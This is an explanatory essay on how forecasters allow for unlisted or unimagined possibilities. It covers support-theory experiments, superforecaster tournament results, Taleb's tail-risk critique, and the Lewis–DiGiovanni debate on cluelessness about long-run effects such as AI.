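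In the first experiment of *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who knew more about the subject made smaller errors but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. In the second, people asked for more reasons for a failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share than people asked for fewer. Those asked for more found the task harder, and seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there weren't many other causes. So a forecaster who struggles to extend her list may become too confident that it is complete.

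The claim that judgments of two alternatives add up to 100% is less certain. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100%, and they cite earlier work that found totals below it. The Toronto result therefore does not always hold. How far any of these results apply to superforecasters is also uncertain, because the participants were students, mechanics and doctors who were not chosen for their forecasting accuracy.

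### A basketball forecast

Forecasters make the same mistake in practice. In *The "Other" Option*, Jacob Steinhardt describes a question he answered while the staff of his forecasting class were practising. It asked which NBA basketball player would average the most points per game between 20 and 27 October. He listed five stars (Giannis Antetokounmpo, Steph Curry, Luka Doncic, Kevin Durant and LeBron James) and left 23% for "other". Ja Morant came first, and neither he nor the player in second place was on the list.

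A single miss doesn't show that 23% was too low, but Steinhardt gives better reasons for thinking that he should have said 60–70%. The league has 30 teams, so even if he considered only the best player on each, his list left out 25 of the 30. If each of his five stars was three times as likely to win as each of those 25, the stars' total chance was

5 / (5 + 25/3) = 37.5%

which leaves 62.5% for "other". Allowing for the second-best player on each team as well, at a quarter of the best players' chances, raises "other" to 70%. The remaining 390 or so players add little. These ratios are guesses, but the calculation shows how many unlikely winners can add up to a likely "other".

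He then checked the first 18 weeks of the 2020–21 season. A list of the six players with the highest season averages would have missed the weekly leader in 8 of them, or 44%. A forecaster at the start of the season wouldn't have those averages, and so should expect to miss more often. A leading player's weekly total typically varied by about 30 points, or 7.5 to 10 points per game, and 17 to 25 players had season averages within that per-game distance of the leader's.

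Steinhardt asked Misha Yagudin, a top-ranked forecaster, to comment. Yagudin blames availability bias, the habit of relying on whatever examples come to mind first. He knew little about basketball, but noticed at once that the result would vary a lot because it covered a single week. When he answers an open-ended question, he asks himself whether he might have forgotten an option that would sound plausible if he heard it. He says this moderates his guesses, and that in trivia games he now gives his best answer a probability of around 20%.

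Yagudin uses the same check on yes-or-no questions. One was whether Saudi Arabia would cancel the Hajj, the annual pilgrimage to Mecca, because of the coronavirus. The wording encouraged forecasters to imagine either a cancellation or a normal pilgrimage. He and his colleagues asked whether there were other solutions and thought of several that seemed plausible and might suit the people involved better, such as a smaller pilgrimage, which would count as "not cancelled". He also warns that forecasters who write detailed scenarios for a geopolitical question can become too attached to one of them.

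### From forgotten possibilities to unknown ones

In all these examples, somebody could have supplied the missing entry. Fischhoff and colleagues had drawn the branches before they removed them, the doctors knew what appendicitis was, and Morant's name was on a public list of about 450 players. The studies show that people give too little probability to possibilities they would recognise as soon as someone mentioned them. A possibility that nobody has conceived is different because no experimenter can put it on the longer list.

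Support theory suggests that intuition will do no better with possibilities a person has never conceived. In the theory, she judges "something else" by the examples she can bring to mind, and these can't include a cause she has never conceived. She can leave room for it only through deliberate reasoning, such as remembering how often her earlier lists failed. The car experiment suggests the same. The participants who weren't mechanics left even less room than the mechanics did, and some of them had probably never heard of certain faults, which is real unawareness. But they may also have been poor judges of how often the familiar faults occur.

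The mechanics raised "all other problems" by only half as much as they should have, but that fraction depended on the tree they were given and which branches had been removed, so it would be a mistake to double every catch-all. Some of the error also has nothing to do with unawareness. The physicians in Tel Aviv could have corrected theirs by writing down all four outcomes and making their probabilities add up to 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues similarly recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at the same level of detail. A forecaster could do this perfectly and still not know how much probability to give to causes that nobody has thought of.

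People can also overlook starting conditions and available choices, which Smithson counts as part of the sample space along with outcomes. A doctor may have missed a disease, a treatment, or a side effect of the treatment she chooses. If she assigns more probability to "none of the above" in her list of diagnoses, she allows only for the missed disease.

A forecaster can also overcorrect. Steinhardt compares the basketball question with predicting which film would earn the most in American cinemas on a weekend in November 2021. About ten films were showing, and most people on a box-office forum expected *Eternals* to take around $25 million, *Clifford* $12 million and *Dune* $5 million. He thought everything outside those three might deserve as little as 1%. If a forecaster reacted to the basketball question by giving "other" 65% here, and one of the three films won, her Brier score on whether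 the winner was on her list would be 0.42 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with almost zero if she had given "other" 1%.

Unpacking can also overcorrect. Suppose a forecaster lists 100 independent ways in which a system could fail and gives each one 1%, because she is reluctant to go any lower. The chance that at least one happens is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the true chance of each were one in ten thousand, the correct figure would be about 1%. Kokotajlo's extinction forecasts, which were on course to total more than 100%, went wrong in a similar way.

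Steinhardt's check against the previous season guards against both mistakes because, like any base rate, it includes outcomes that the forecaster hasn't listed. But it needs a series of similar questions, like the weekly ones in a basketball season.

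## What have superforecasters been tested on?

Steinhardt could check his basketball forecast against a previous season because the league plays every week. Political forecasters rarely have a series of similar events to check against, so IARPA asked them many questions on different subjects and scored the same people on all of them. The questions included who would win Russia's 2012 presidential election, whether China's growth would exceed a certain rate in a given quarter, and whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Most were about events between a month and a year ahead. Five university-based teams submitted probabilities daily and competed to be the most accurate, as Chang, Chen and colleagues explain in *Developing expert political judgment* (2016).

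### The margin of victory

The Good Judgment Project beat its opponents, with average Brier scores 25% to 70% lower than theirs on more than 400 questions over four years, according to *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022). The opponents were IARPA's official control group, the other research teams, and a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded on the answers. Kokotajlo reports that the project beat the control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. A 60% margin would mean, for example, a Brier score of 0.16 when the control group scored 0.40, on a scale from 0 to 2.

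The superforecasters' advantage also lasted. About 70% of them kept their status from one year to the next, compared with about 2% expected from luck alone. Over the whole tournament, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead.

The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30% overstates the result. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), written by Yagudin and others for the research consultancy Arb, traces the figure to a study that had no pool made up only of superforecasters. In that study, the analysts were beaten by the project's best formula for combining forecasts, which the researchers picked afterwards from about twenty. It gave more weight to people with good records, then pushed the result towards 0% or 100%. A plain average of the project's forecasters did notably worse than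 the analysts, and the project's prediction market did about as well as the analysts' market. The tournament is good evidence that some people forecast much better than others and that skilful pooling helps, but much weaker evidence that generalists beat specialists.

### Which questions the forecasters got

IARPA wanted questions that would separate good forecasters from bad ones and give both quick feedback. According to Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, the question writers therefore aimed for events that they judged 10% to 90% likely and whose outcomes they could check soon. One suitable question was whether Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would collapse in 2013. Asking whether the American stock market would rise tomorrow was too hard, because virtually nobody can do better than chance. Virtually everyone would correctly predict whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people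 tomorrow, so that question was too easy.

This was a sensible way to compare forecasters, but it barely tests forecasts of rare events. Suppose a tournament asked 400 questions about unrelated events, each with a true chance of one in a thousand. There is a 67% chance that none of them would happen. If none did, a forecaster who correctly said 0.1% every time would finish about a millionth of a point behind one who said 0.01%, so the tournament would rank the worse forecaster higher.

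The forecasters did use very low and very high probabilities. In the tournament data that *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) analyses, 19% of forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%. Many of the extreme forecasts came late. Of the 888,328 forecasts, more than 109,000 were at most 5% or at least 95% and were made in the last two weeks before a question closed. Recognising when a question has become nearly settled is a different skill from judging the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

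The selection also leaves out anything that nobody thought to ask about. IARPA required questions that a judge could settle later, so somebody had to conceive of each event and define it precisely. Friedman and colleagues mention upheavals that most political analysts missed or confidently ruled out, including the Arab Spring, Brexit and the election of Donald Trump. Brexit and Trump were on the ballot, so a tournament could easily have scored forecasts of them. But a question writer in the autumn of 2010 would have had to imagine the Arab uprisings before asking about them. Without a question, the uprisings would not have affected any forecaster's score, even if they took every forecaster by surprise.

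### Why a forecast can survive a missing route

One of the tournament's questions was whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person in 2013. Suppose, with invented figures, that a forecaster finds such an incident in 8 of the previous 20 years, a base rate of 40%. She also estimates the probability by adding up the ways it could happen. She gives 15% to a coastguard firing on a fishing boat, 10% to a fight during a boarding and 3% to a clash between navies, which makes 28% if she ignores overlaps.

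She then reads the reports on the eight fatal years and finds that in two of them people died in ways not on her list, such as a ramming. The base rate counts deaths from any cause, so those two years contribute 10 of its 40 percentage points. It also includes the years in which something she would never have thought of prevented a death.

The old frequency can even allow for a route that has never occurred anywhere, because each route she missed was once new, and the fatal years include those when it first appeared. This depends on new routes continuing to appear about as often as they used to. The Good–Turing estimate for the naturalist's moths depended on the same condition.

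Some evidence suggests that forecasters benefit from using comparison classes. Kokotajlo describes how the Good Judgment Project asked people who had taken its training to tag their explanations with the principles they had used. Only the use of comparison classes was correlated with significantly better forecasts. Perhaps better forecasters are more inclined to use comparison classes. But if routes that forecasters had failed to list were ruining forecasts of this kind, we would expect a method that ignores routes to help, and it seems to.

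### Where the base rate fails

Base rates are less useful when there is no suitable class of past cases. By 1997 the world had gone 52 years without a nuclear attack, so the simplest count gave a rate of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible yearly rate as equally probable, gives a 32% chance of an attack in the next 25 years from the same record. Almost all of the difference comes from what the forecaster assumed before she looked at the record, so the record can't be used to choose between the two answers.

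A count can also mislead when the process behind it has changed. If all eight of the fatal years in the South China Sea fell in the last ten, the rate is 40% over 20 years but 80% over ten. To decide whether the change will last, the forecaster needs some understanding of why it happened. Kokotajlo notes that people often call a situation such as the war in Syria unprecedented, dismiss the historical averages, and turn out to be wrong. But sometimes the world has changed, and a forecaster can't tell that from the base rate alone.

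If nobody has conceived of the event, a forecaster has no past cases to count. At most, she can look up how often past years included an upheaval that commentators had not discussed, which would give her a figure only for "something else".

### How much detail the numbers carry

Friedman and colleagues tested whether forecasters can distinguish probabilities as close as 65% and 75%. People who distrust numerical forecasts often doubt this, though they accept that an analyst can tell "likely" from "unlikely". The study covered 1,832 people who had answered at least 25 of the tournament's questions in a year. Friedman and colleagues rounded their forecasts on 380 yes-or-no questions and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became.

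They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into equal bins and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, which roughly match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 93% becomes 83.3%. Two bins correspond to reporting only "we judge that this will happen". Seven bins correspond to the likelihood terms that American intelligence agencies have recommended, from "remote" to "almost certain". The table gives the median increase in the Brier score, where a higher score means lower accuracy.

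| Group | Median Brier score before rounding (0-to-1 scale) | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained people working alone | 0.162 | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 0.100 | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.032 | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |
| All forecasters | 0.121 | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |

The mean losses for superforecasters are much larger, at 40%, 236% and 562%, but these percentages make the loss of accuracy look worse than it is. If a superforecaster gives 2% to something that doesn't happen, her score is 0.0004. Rounding her forecast to the middle of the lowest of seven bins, about 7%, raises the score to 0.005, nearly thirteen times as high, although both scores are excellent. More importantly, rounding made superforecasters less accurate in every part of the probability scale, though only slightly around 50%. Friedman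 and colleagues estimate that the average superforecaster could reliably distinguish about 11 levels of probability.

This was a recalculation, since every forecaster had given numbers and none had to answer in words. But answering in words would hardly have restored the lost detail. The result bears on unawareness because these forecasters can't have listed every way the 380 events could happen, yet their probabilities were still informative to within about ten percentage points. So on questions like these, failing to list every way an event could happen is no reason to give vague answers instead of numbers.

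Friedman and colleagues found the same pattern at the shorter and longer horizons in their data, but even the longer horizons were short. The average forecast was made 76 days before its question closed, and they say they can't draw conclusions about horizons of several years.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Evidence on longer-range forecasts is scarce, partly because old forecasts are hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that has looked into forecasts of ten years or more, finds that many are too imprecise to judge right or wrong. Others depend on information that is hard to find, or on statistics that nobody reliably collects any more.

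*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts that Tetlock had collected decades earlier. In 1988 he asked 13 people how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, with a test explosion to prove it, within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he asked 34 people about nearly the same list and added questions about secessions and border changes. By 2022 he could score all the answers. The study compared specialists in each subject with educated generalists. None of them were superforecasters, because the Good Judgment Project did not start until years later.

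| | Nuclear weapons | Borders and secession |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a 25-year deadline | 42 | 40 |
| Changes that happened within 25 years | 5 (12%) | 9 (23%) |
| Specialists' average Brier score, all horizons (0-to-1 scale) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Generalists' average Brier score, all horizons (0-to-1 scale) | 0.057 | 0.092 |

The specialists did clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons. Their average score worsened from about 0.02 at five years to 0.05 at 25. On the 25-year questions, giving every country 0% would have scored 0.12, and giving every country 12%, a figure nobody could have known in advance, would have scored about 0.10. The specialists didn't do better simply by predicting proliferation more often, because when they put a country above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and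 Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

On borders the specialists had no advantage, and everyone's accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast. At 25 years both groups scored about 0.15, modestly better than the 0.17 they would have got by giving every border the true base rate of 23%. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on the study, suggests that specialists may have had an advantage on nuclear proliferation because the subject is so technical that an informed reader of the news will almost certainly miss something important. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply by Tetlock and his co-author, adds that the nuclear specialists did better than the generalists at every threshold a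 decision maker might set for raising an alarm, while the border specialists did not.

The design is a good reason for caution. Only four participants in 1988 and eleven in 1997 were nuclear specialists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and could not choose a probability between 0% and 10%, so 65% of all answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also chose the topics because they change slowly. They included only events with a base rate of 5% to 25% over 25 years, and they concede that they asked easy questions in a calm period of history.

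Forecasters could also answer the questions correctly without thinking of every way an event might happen. A North Korean bomb would count whether the country made it from plutonium or uranium, alone or with help. So the study suggests that forecasts of a named event can sometimes be accurate over 25 years even if forecasters miss some of the routes to it, at least where the underlying causes are stable and somebody understands them.

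That stability matters more as the horizon lengthens. If a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance in five years and expects the risk to stay constant, she should give it 36% in ten years and 67% in 25. Most participants who started at 10% or more raised their figures by less than constant risk implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest to the implied increase. But the calculation assumes that every five-year period carries the same risk as the first. Tetlock and colleagues point out that their best forecasters may therefore be the most vulnerable to a sudden change in the base rate.

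A single nuclear attack could also have reversed the rankings. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5% chance to nuclear weapons being used in combat within ten years and 11% within 25 years. The generalists gave 13% and 18%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better, averaging 0.01 compared with the generalists' 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if one had come in the first ten years, the specialists would have averaged 0.85 and the generalists 0.73. Nobody can tell from a single outcome whether the specialists judged the risk well or were lucky.

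### The quarrel with Taleb

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, thinks tournaments of this kind are the wrong tool for catastrophes. In 2022 he and two co-authors called superforecasting a masquerade. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers replied in *False Dichotomy Alert*, and Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023) responded in *The Probability Conflation*.

Taleb's main argument is that the chance of crossing a threshold says little about the harm beyond it. Let X be the number of people a war kills and K a threshold, say 100,000. A yes-or-no forecast gives P(X > K), the chance that the war kills more than K people. Someone preparing for the war also needs to know how many deaths to expect from outcomes beyond the threshold:

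G = K × P(X > K) + ∫ P(X > x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The product counts only K deaths for each war beyond the threshold, and the integral adds the deaths above K. Taleb and colleagues stress that the integral can be larger than the product.

How large it is depends on how quickly the chance of a bigger war falls off. In a Pareto distribution, a standard model for quantities with extreme values, P(X > x) = (L/x)^α, where L sets the scale and α is the tail exponent. If α is 3, a war twice as deadly is eight times less likely. If α is 1.1, it is only about half as likely. As long as α is above 1, the integral comes to K × P(X > K)/(α − 1). Adding the two parts and dividing by P(X > K) gives the average size of a war that crosses the threshold:

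average beyond K = K × α / (α − 1)

| Tail exponent α | Average beyond K | With K = 100,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5K | 150,000 |
| 2 | 2K | 200,000 |
| 1.1 | 11K | 1.1 million |
| 1.05 | 21K | 2.1 million |
| 1 or less | no finite average | no finite average |

Suppose a superforecaster gives a 5% chance to a war that kills more than 100,000 people. At that probability, the expected number of deaths is 7,500 if the exponent α is 3 and 55,000 if it is 1.1. If she improves her forecast from 5% to 6%, both figures rise by a fifth, which is small compared with the sevenfold difference between them. Her Brier score would not show which exponent was right, because the question resolves the same way whether 110,000 people die or 11 million.

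Taleb and colleagues put the exponent for pandemics and wars well below 1, where the formula gives no finite average. A real war can't kill more people than are alive, so the true average is finite, but it depends heavily on that limit. For example, with an exponent of 0.5 and a limit of 8 billion deaths, the average war with more than 100,000 deaths would kill about 28 million people. Lowering the limit to 1 billion would reduce that average to about 10 million.

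They add that a small error in a probability can produce a huge error in an estimate, based on it, of how bad an event might be. Suppose a planner wants the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, but the toll she finds has a 2% chance. The correct toll is 1.26 times hers when the tail exponent α is 3, and four times hers when α is 0.5.

Taleb and colleagues go too far, though, when they conclude that skill at forecasting whether a threshold will be crossed gives no information about the harm. Expected harm is the chance of crossing the threshold multiplied by the average harm when it is crossed, so if the shape of the tail stays the same, halving the chance halves the expected harm. They would answer that the shape rarely stays the same, and that a change can make crossings rarer but deadlier. They are right that nobody can learn the average harm from yes-or-no questions about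 a single threshold, but a planner still needs to know the chance of crossing it.

Tetlock, Lu and Mellers reply that they never set out to measure the tails of distributions. IARPA wanted intelligence analysts to give better probabilities on near-term questions, and some of those questions, such as the chance of a minor naval clash, may give early warning of a larger war. They compare forecasting to a detector that has to catch real threats without too many false alarms. On their illustrative figures, a decision maker who wants to catch half of the real threats would get false alarms in 16% of harmless cases with superforecasters and 31% with regular forecasters. If she wants to catch 99%, the rates rise to 90% and 96%, so the superforecasters' advantage shrinks from 15 percentage points to 6.

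Their other argument is that we can't avoid judging probabilities. If every imaginable catastrophe justified precautions, anyone with a frightening story could stop any new technology, as they illustrate with the fears about the Large Hadron Collider. Choosing which stories to take seriously means judging how likely they are, even if nobody writes the numbers down. This is a strong reply to people who reject probabilities altogether, but it doesn't show that anyone's probabilities for rare catastrophes are accurate.

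Tetlock, Lu and Mellers acknowledge that no one had tested whether their methods of selecting and training forecasters could produce teams able to cope with tail risks. They also see sound statistical reasons to expect the benefit of those methods to shrink towards zero as events become rarer, though they say neither side knows how soon. At the time, Tetlock and two colleagues were starting to study how well superforecasters and specialists judge such risks.

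The logarithmic score, which Tetlock and colleagues recommend for catastrophes, would help a little. When an event happens, a forecaster who gave it probability p receives a penalty of −ln(p), which is 4.6 if she gave it 1% and 9.2 if she gave it 0.01%. Under the Brier rule the penalties are 0.98 and 0.9998, so she has little reason to care which of the two probabilities she reports. But the logarithmic rule still can't score her until the event happens, and somebody must have written a question about it.

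### Rare events and unimagined ones

The dispute with Taleb is mostly about events that people can already describe. A war's death toll, for example, could be anywhere from zero to the population of the world, and even the most extreme outcome doesn't require a new category. The difficulty he raises would remain even for a forecaster who could list every possible outcome.

COVID-19 belongs mainly in this group. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers point out that microbiology textbooks had warned of such a pandemic 20 years earlier, and they call it a "grayish" swan, closer to an expected event than to Taleb's black swans. A forecaster in 2015 could have given a probability that a new respiratory virus would kill more than a million people within ten years. She could have started from past pandemics, without knowing which animal the virus would come from or which city would report it first. She would have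 known what she was estimating, though her estimate might have been poor because large pandemics are rare and vary so much in size.

Better estimates of this kind would have been useful. Taleb and colleagues ask whether moving the chance of a clash in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would change any practical decision. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers ask what a prudent American president would have done if briefings in the autumn of 2019 had raised his probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. He could have ordered masks and ventilators without a description of the virus.

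For other decisions, such as whether to close schools, the category "a new respiratory virus" was too broad, because it covered both diseases that mainly kill children and diseases that mainly kill the old. A government planning in 2015 could still have listed those two cases and given each a probability. But no superforecaster has a track record on features of a disease that no doctor had yet thought of, because nobody could have written questions about them.

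## Does accuracy in geopolitics show that unknown mechanisms can be allowed for?

IARPA's forecasters gave informative probabilities for events without being able to list every way those events might happen. In *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, Gregory Lewis (2023) draws a wider lesson from such records for people who want to judge their actions by all the consequences, however distant. He gives the example of a donor who can be fairly confident that money for the Against Malaria Foundation does more good in the short run than money for Make-a-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. Over centuries, though, the result may depend more on whether saving children raises or lowers the population, and on how a larger population affects economic growth, science and political stability. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen argues that the donor's evidence about these long-run effects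 is too ambiguous for her to prefer either donation. Lewis thinks she can make a best guess that will be better than nothing.

Nobody can check a guess about the consequences of a donation over centuries, so Lewis looks at how well people answer complicated questions that can be checked sooner.

### Lewis's own forecasts

In December 2017 Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting website that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, asked whether any EU country besides the UK would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. The question covered 27 countries, and several had elections coming. Lewis answered 10% the next day, without looking up which parties wanted a referendum or how they were polling. No country scheduled one, and his Brier score was 0.02.

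That figure is on the 0-to-2 scale, which GJ Open uses according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, so 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. Lewis's average is about 0.23, on subjects he says he knows very little about, including foreign legislation and property prices. The median forecaster's average on the same questions is about 0.32. Both did much better than someone who says 50% to everything, though one reader, who took the figures to be on the 0-to-1 scale, asked why the median forecaster had done worse.

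It's easy to beat 0.5, however. If the changes described in yes-or-no questions happened 20% of the time, someone who answered 20% to every question would average 0.32. If they happened 13% of the time, someone who always answered 13% would average 0.23. So a person might match these scores by knowing how often such changes happen, and nothing else about the countries or people involved. Lewis says his 10% for the referendum came mostly from a base rate.

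He expects the objection that distant consequences have no base rates, and replies that forecasters often have to go well beyond the base rates they have. His example is whether Mick Mulvaney, Donald Trump's acting chief of staff in early 2019, would last the year. A forecaster can look up how long people in that job usually stay. But if the press then reports that Mulvaney's job is at risk, she can't work out from past departures whether to raise her probability of his leaving from 10% to 11% or to 67%. She must judge how far to trust an anonymous source, how unhappy the president is, and whether being impeached would make the president more likely to dismiss people or distract him from doing so. She may also have missed something more important than any of these. Yet she still settles on a single probability, and probabilities reached this way tend to beat chance.

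Lewis concludes that the donor's problem differs from the forecaster's "in degree, but not (as best as I can tell) in kind". He also uses the forecasting record to answer Philip Trammell, who suggests that guesses on a hard question may do no better than chance until a person has thought for some minimum time, which might be thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis argues that the minimum is probably nearer the short end, because forecasters beat chance after so little thought. The referendum score measures a snap judgement, since he never revised that forecast. The average scores are weaker evidence that brief thought is enough, because the site scores every day on which a forecast stands, and people can revise their forecasts as the answer becomes clearer.

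### Clifton and DiGiovanni's reply

In his 2025 essays, Anthony DiGiovanni accepts that superforecasters have an impressive record. But he argues, crediting the main points to Jesse Clifton, that we can learn very little from it about the questions that worry him.

One reason accuracy in geopolitics may not carry over to questions about advanced AI is that the mechanisms in geopolitics are more familiar. The length of the war in Ukraine depends on how people respond to social forces that forecasters know fairly well. They may miss a particular mutiny or peace offer, but they have seen others like it. DiGiovanni contrasts this with whether a campaign for some AI regulation would make a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) more or less likely to lock in bad values permanently. The answer may depend on how a new kind of intelligent agent develops, which nobody has seen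 happen. The mechanisms a forecaster has missed in such a case may be quite unlike the ones she knows.

Forecasters have coped with new mechanisms in war, as Lewis could point out. But when a new weapon enters a war, most of the other causes are familiar, so the record of earlier wars is still informative. With superintelligence, there may be no such familiar background.

DiGiovanni accepts that intuition can handle complicated information better than one might expect, but also argues that results on familiar subjects, such as the rounding experiment's, can't show how precisely people judge unfamiliar ones. This leaves a gap in Lewis's evidence, but it doesn't show that intuition fails on unfamiliar subjects.

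DiGiovanni has some evidence that forecasters fail to allow for unknown mechanisms. Superforecasters' probabilities for catastrophes caused by AI differ by several orders of magnitude, even after long debate, and he argues that this wouldn't persist if they could all sense the effect of every important mechanism. If one forecaster says 0.01% and another says 1%, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. But they may have the same list of mechanisms and weigh it differently, so their disagreement is better evidence of imprecision than of unawareness. Agreement wouldn't have shown that they had allowed for unknown mechanisms either, because they could all have missed the same one.

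In a later summary, *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) counts research on near-term forecasting as weak evidence that people's intuitions about total consequences beat chance. But he says these intuitions may follow something other than the truth. For example, people may be more likely to think of hypotheses they find interesting, and those may favour one side. A forecaster who is biased about elections can correct herself once the votes are counted, but she would get no such feedback about the far future, where bias could make her guesses worse than chance.

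### Forecasting an event and valuing everything that follows

The reply concerns a harder task than forecasting. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) questions people's intuitive comparisons of the overall consequences of different strategies. According to the 2026 summary, someone who prefers one action to another for impartial reasons must expect it to have better total consequences "across the cosmos".

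An invented example shows how much this adds. Suppose the effects of a proposed AI law that people can name are worth +10 on some scale, after allowing for their probabilities, and that the law also has a 5% chance of leading to something nobody has thought of. If u is the average value of those unimagined outcomes, the law's expected value is

10 + 0.05u

The total is 25 if u is +300 and −5 if u is −300, in which case the law does more harm than good. Unlisted causes could change the chance of finding the missing aircraft in the sea by no more than the catch-all's probability, but u has no such limit. The patient with the two medicines could choose u, but nobody can choose it here, because it is supposed to measure how good or bad the unimagined outcomes would be.

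DiGiovanni argues that not knowing which way the surprises will point is no reason to set u at zero, which would assume that good and bad surprises exactly balance. An example by the philosopher James Joyce shows when such a balance can be assumed. Someone draws a coin from an urn in which every coin biased towards grey has a partner equally biased towards black. The chance of grey is one half, however strong the biases are, because the urn's contents are known to be symmetrical. When the example came up in an online question session in July 2026 (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026, in *AMA*), DiGiovanni accepted this answer for the coin. But he thinks there are reasons to doubt the symmetry for the law's unimagined effects, such as biases in which hypotheses occur to people.

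Coarse awareness makes the named effects hard to value as well. A forecaster can give a probability to "AI takes over" by treating it as one outcome, if she defines it clearly enough for someone to check whether it happened. But to value it, she has to average over everything such an AI might do next.

Comparing two actions also depends on very small differences. Suppose a forecaster correctly places the chance of a catastrophe between 8% and 12%, and a campaign would change it by a thousandth of a percentage point. She couldn't infer from that range whether the campaign would raise or lower the chance. DiGiovanni says he knows of no evidence that people can predict such rare effects precisely. He adds that small errors build up when an estimate combines several factors. If each of five factors could vary twofold, their product could vary 32-fold.

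Most of these difficulties disappear when the task is to forecast a named event, because a mechanism the forecaster has missed matters only through its effect on whether the event happens. Clifton and DiGiovanni's points still apply in a weaker form. A new mechanism can make past frequencies misleading, precision on one kind of question may not carry over to another, and when forecasters disagree widely, some of them are badly wrong. A forecaster should therefore be less sure of her probability, but she can still give one.

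### When to trust an intuition

DiGiovanni thinks people can trust their intuition to have allowed well enough for unawareness when they understand the mechanisms that produce the consequences and have consistently succeeded in similar cases. Someone about to eat a sandwich meets both conditions. She knows roughly how bread and cheese affect the body, so she would need a special reason to suppose that some hidden process makes this sandwich deadly. She has also eaten thousands of other meals safely.

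The conditions he proposes for comparing actions are stricter than an event forecast requires. Insurers priced annuities from tables of past deaths long before anyone knew that bacteria cause disease. They understood little about why people died, but their record of similar cases was enough as long as people kept dying at about the same rate. Understanding the causes becomes more important when such a rate may change.

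Forecasters have much of what DiGiovanni asks for when the question is whether a war will end within a year. They know how exhaustion, money, allies and changes of leader have ended other wars, and superforecasters have a good record on political questions over that horizon. Something they missed could still end the war early, but their comparison class includes past wars that ended in ways few people expected. Their record is much weaker evidence that they can forecast whether the war will end within ten years.

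The conditions hold in part for the share of American companies that will use AI in 2030. Companies adopted computers and the internet for reasons that forecasters can study, such as price, staff skills and pressure from competitors, and annual surveys of AI use show whether the forecasts are on course. But AI might spread differently. AI systems could choose and install other software without a manager's decision, or a government could withdraw the most capable systems after an accident. A forecaster who has thought of these possibilities can include them, but they are examples of what a record based on computers leaves out. She can allow for others by spreading her probability more widely than that record suggests, and the share will stay between zero and 100% whatever she has missed. She should also ask what the survey will count as "using AI" in 2030, because the meaning may change a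 lot by then.

Neither condition holds for the question of what the most powerful people or machines will value a century after superintelligence arrives. DiGiovanni names several things that might decide it, including how these people or machines revise their values on reflection, when those values become fixed, and whether AI systems fight one another. Each of these covers mechanisms that nobody yet understands. There are no earlier cases, and the answers that come to mind, such as "human values", are so broad that they include both admirable and terrible futures. A forecaster could give 30% to "values that most people alive today would reject", but other people couldn't judge from her record how seriously to take that number.

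In the July 2026 session, Ben West asked DiGiovanni whether such long-run effects are hard to judge because people have yet to develop the right theory, because nobody can observe the far future to test one, or because no theory could account for the most important factors. DiGiovanni chose mainly the first reason, and said that a theory could in principle be good enough even if nobody could test it against the far future. He would therefore accept a very good understanding of the mechanisms without a record of success, but he wouldn't accept success on nearer questions as a substitute for that understanding, even if AI made forecasts several years ahead much better calibrated.

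### Where is the threshold?

Richard Ngo objects that people face the same problem in everyday life. As DiGiovanni summarises his argument, nobody can model all the consequences of even a fairly simple decision, or is even aware of them all. Presumably we can still make such decisions well, so it isn't clear why unawareness should stop us from deciding well when we try to do good on a larger scale.

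DiGiovanni answers that unawareness defeats a comparison when the result depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. For the AI law, the threshold is a u of −200, where the law's expected value falls to zero. If every defensible value of u is higher, the law is worth having. If the defensible values run from −300 to +300, the verdict depends on an arbitrary choice among them. The definition is clear enough, but people still have to decide which values are defensible, and Ngo's objection applies to that decision.

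In the summer of 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Several entrants doubt that anyone can locate the threshold. One points out that unawareness concerns what lies outside people's models, so they can't check whether their model of sandwiches leaves out less than their model of the far future does. Experience of other sandwiches helps only if a new one is similar, and experience of earlier attempts to improve the world is weaker evidence of the same sort.

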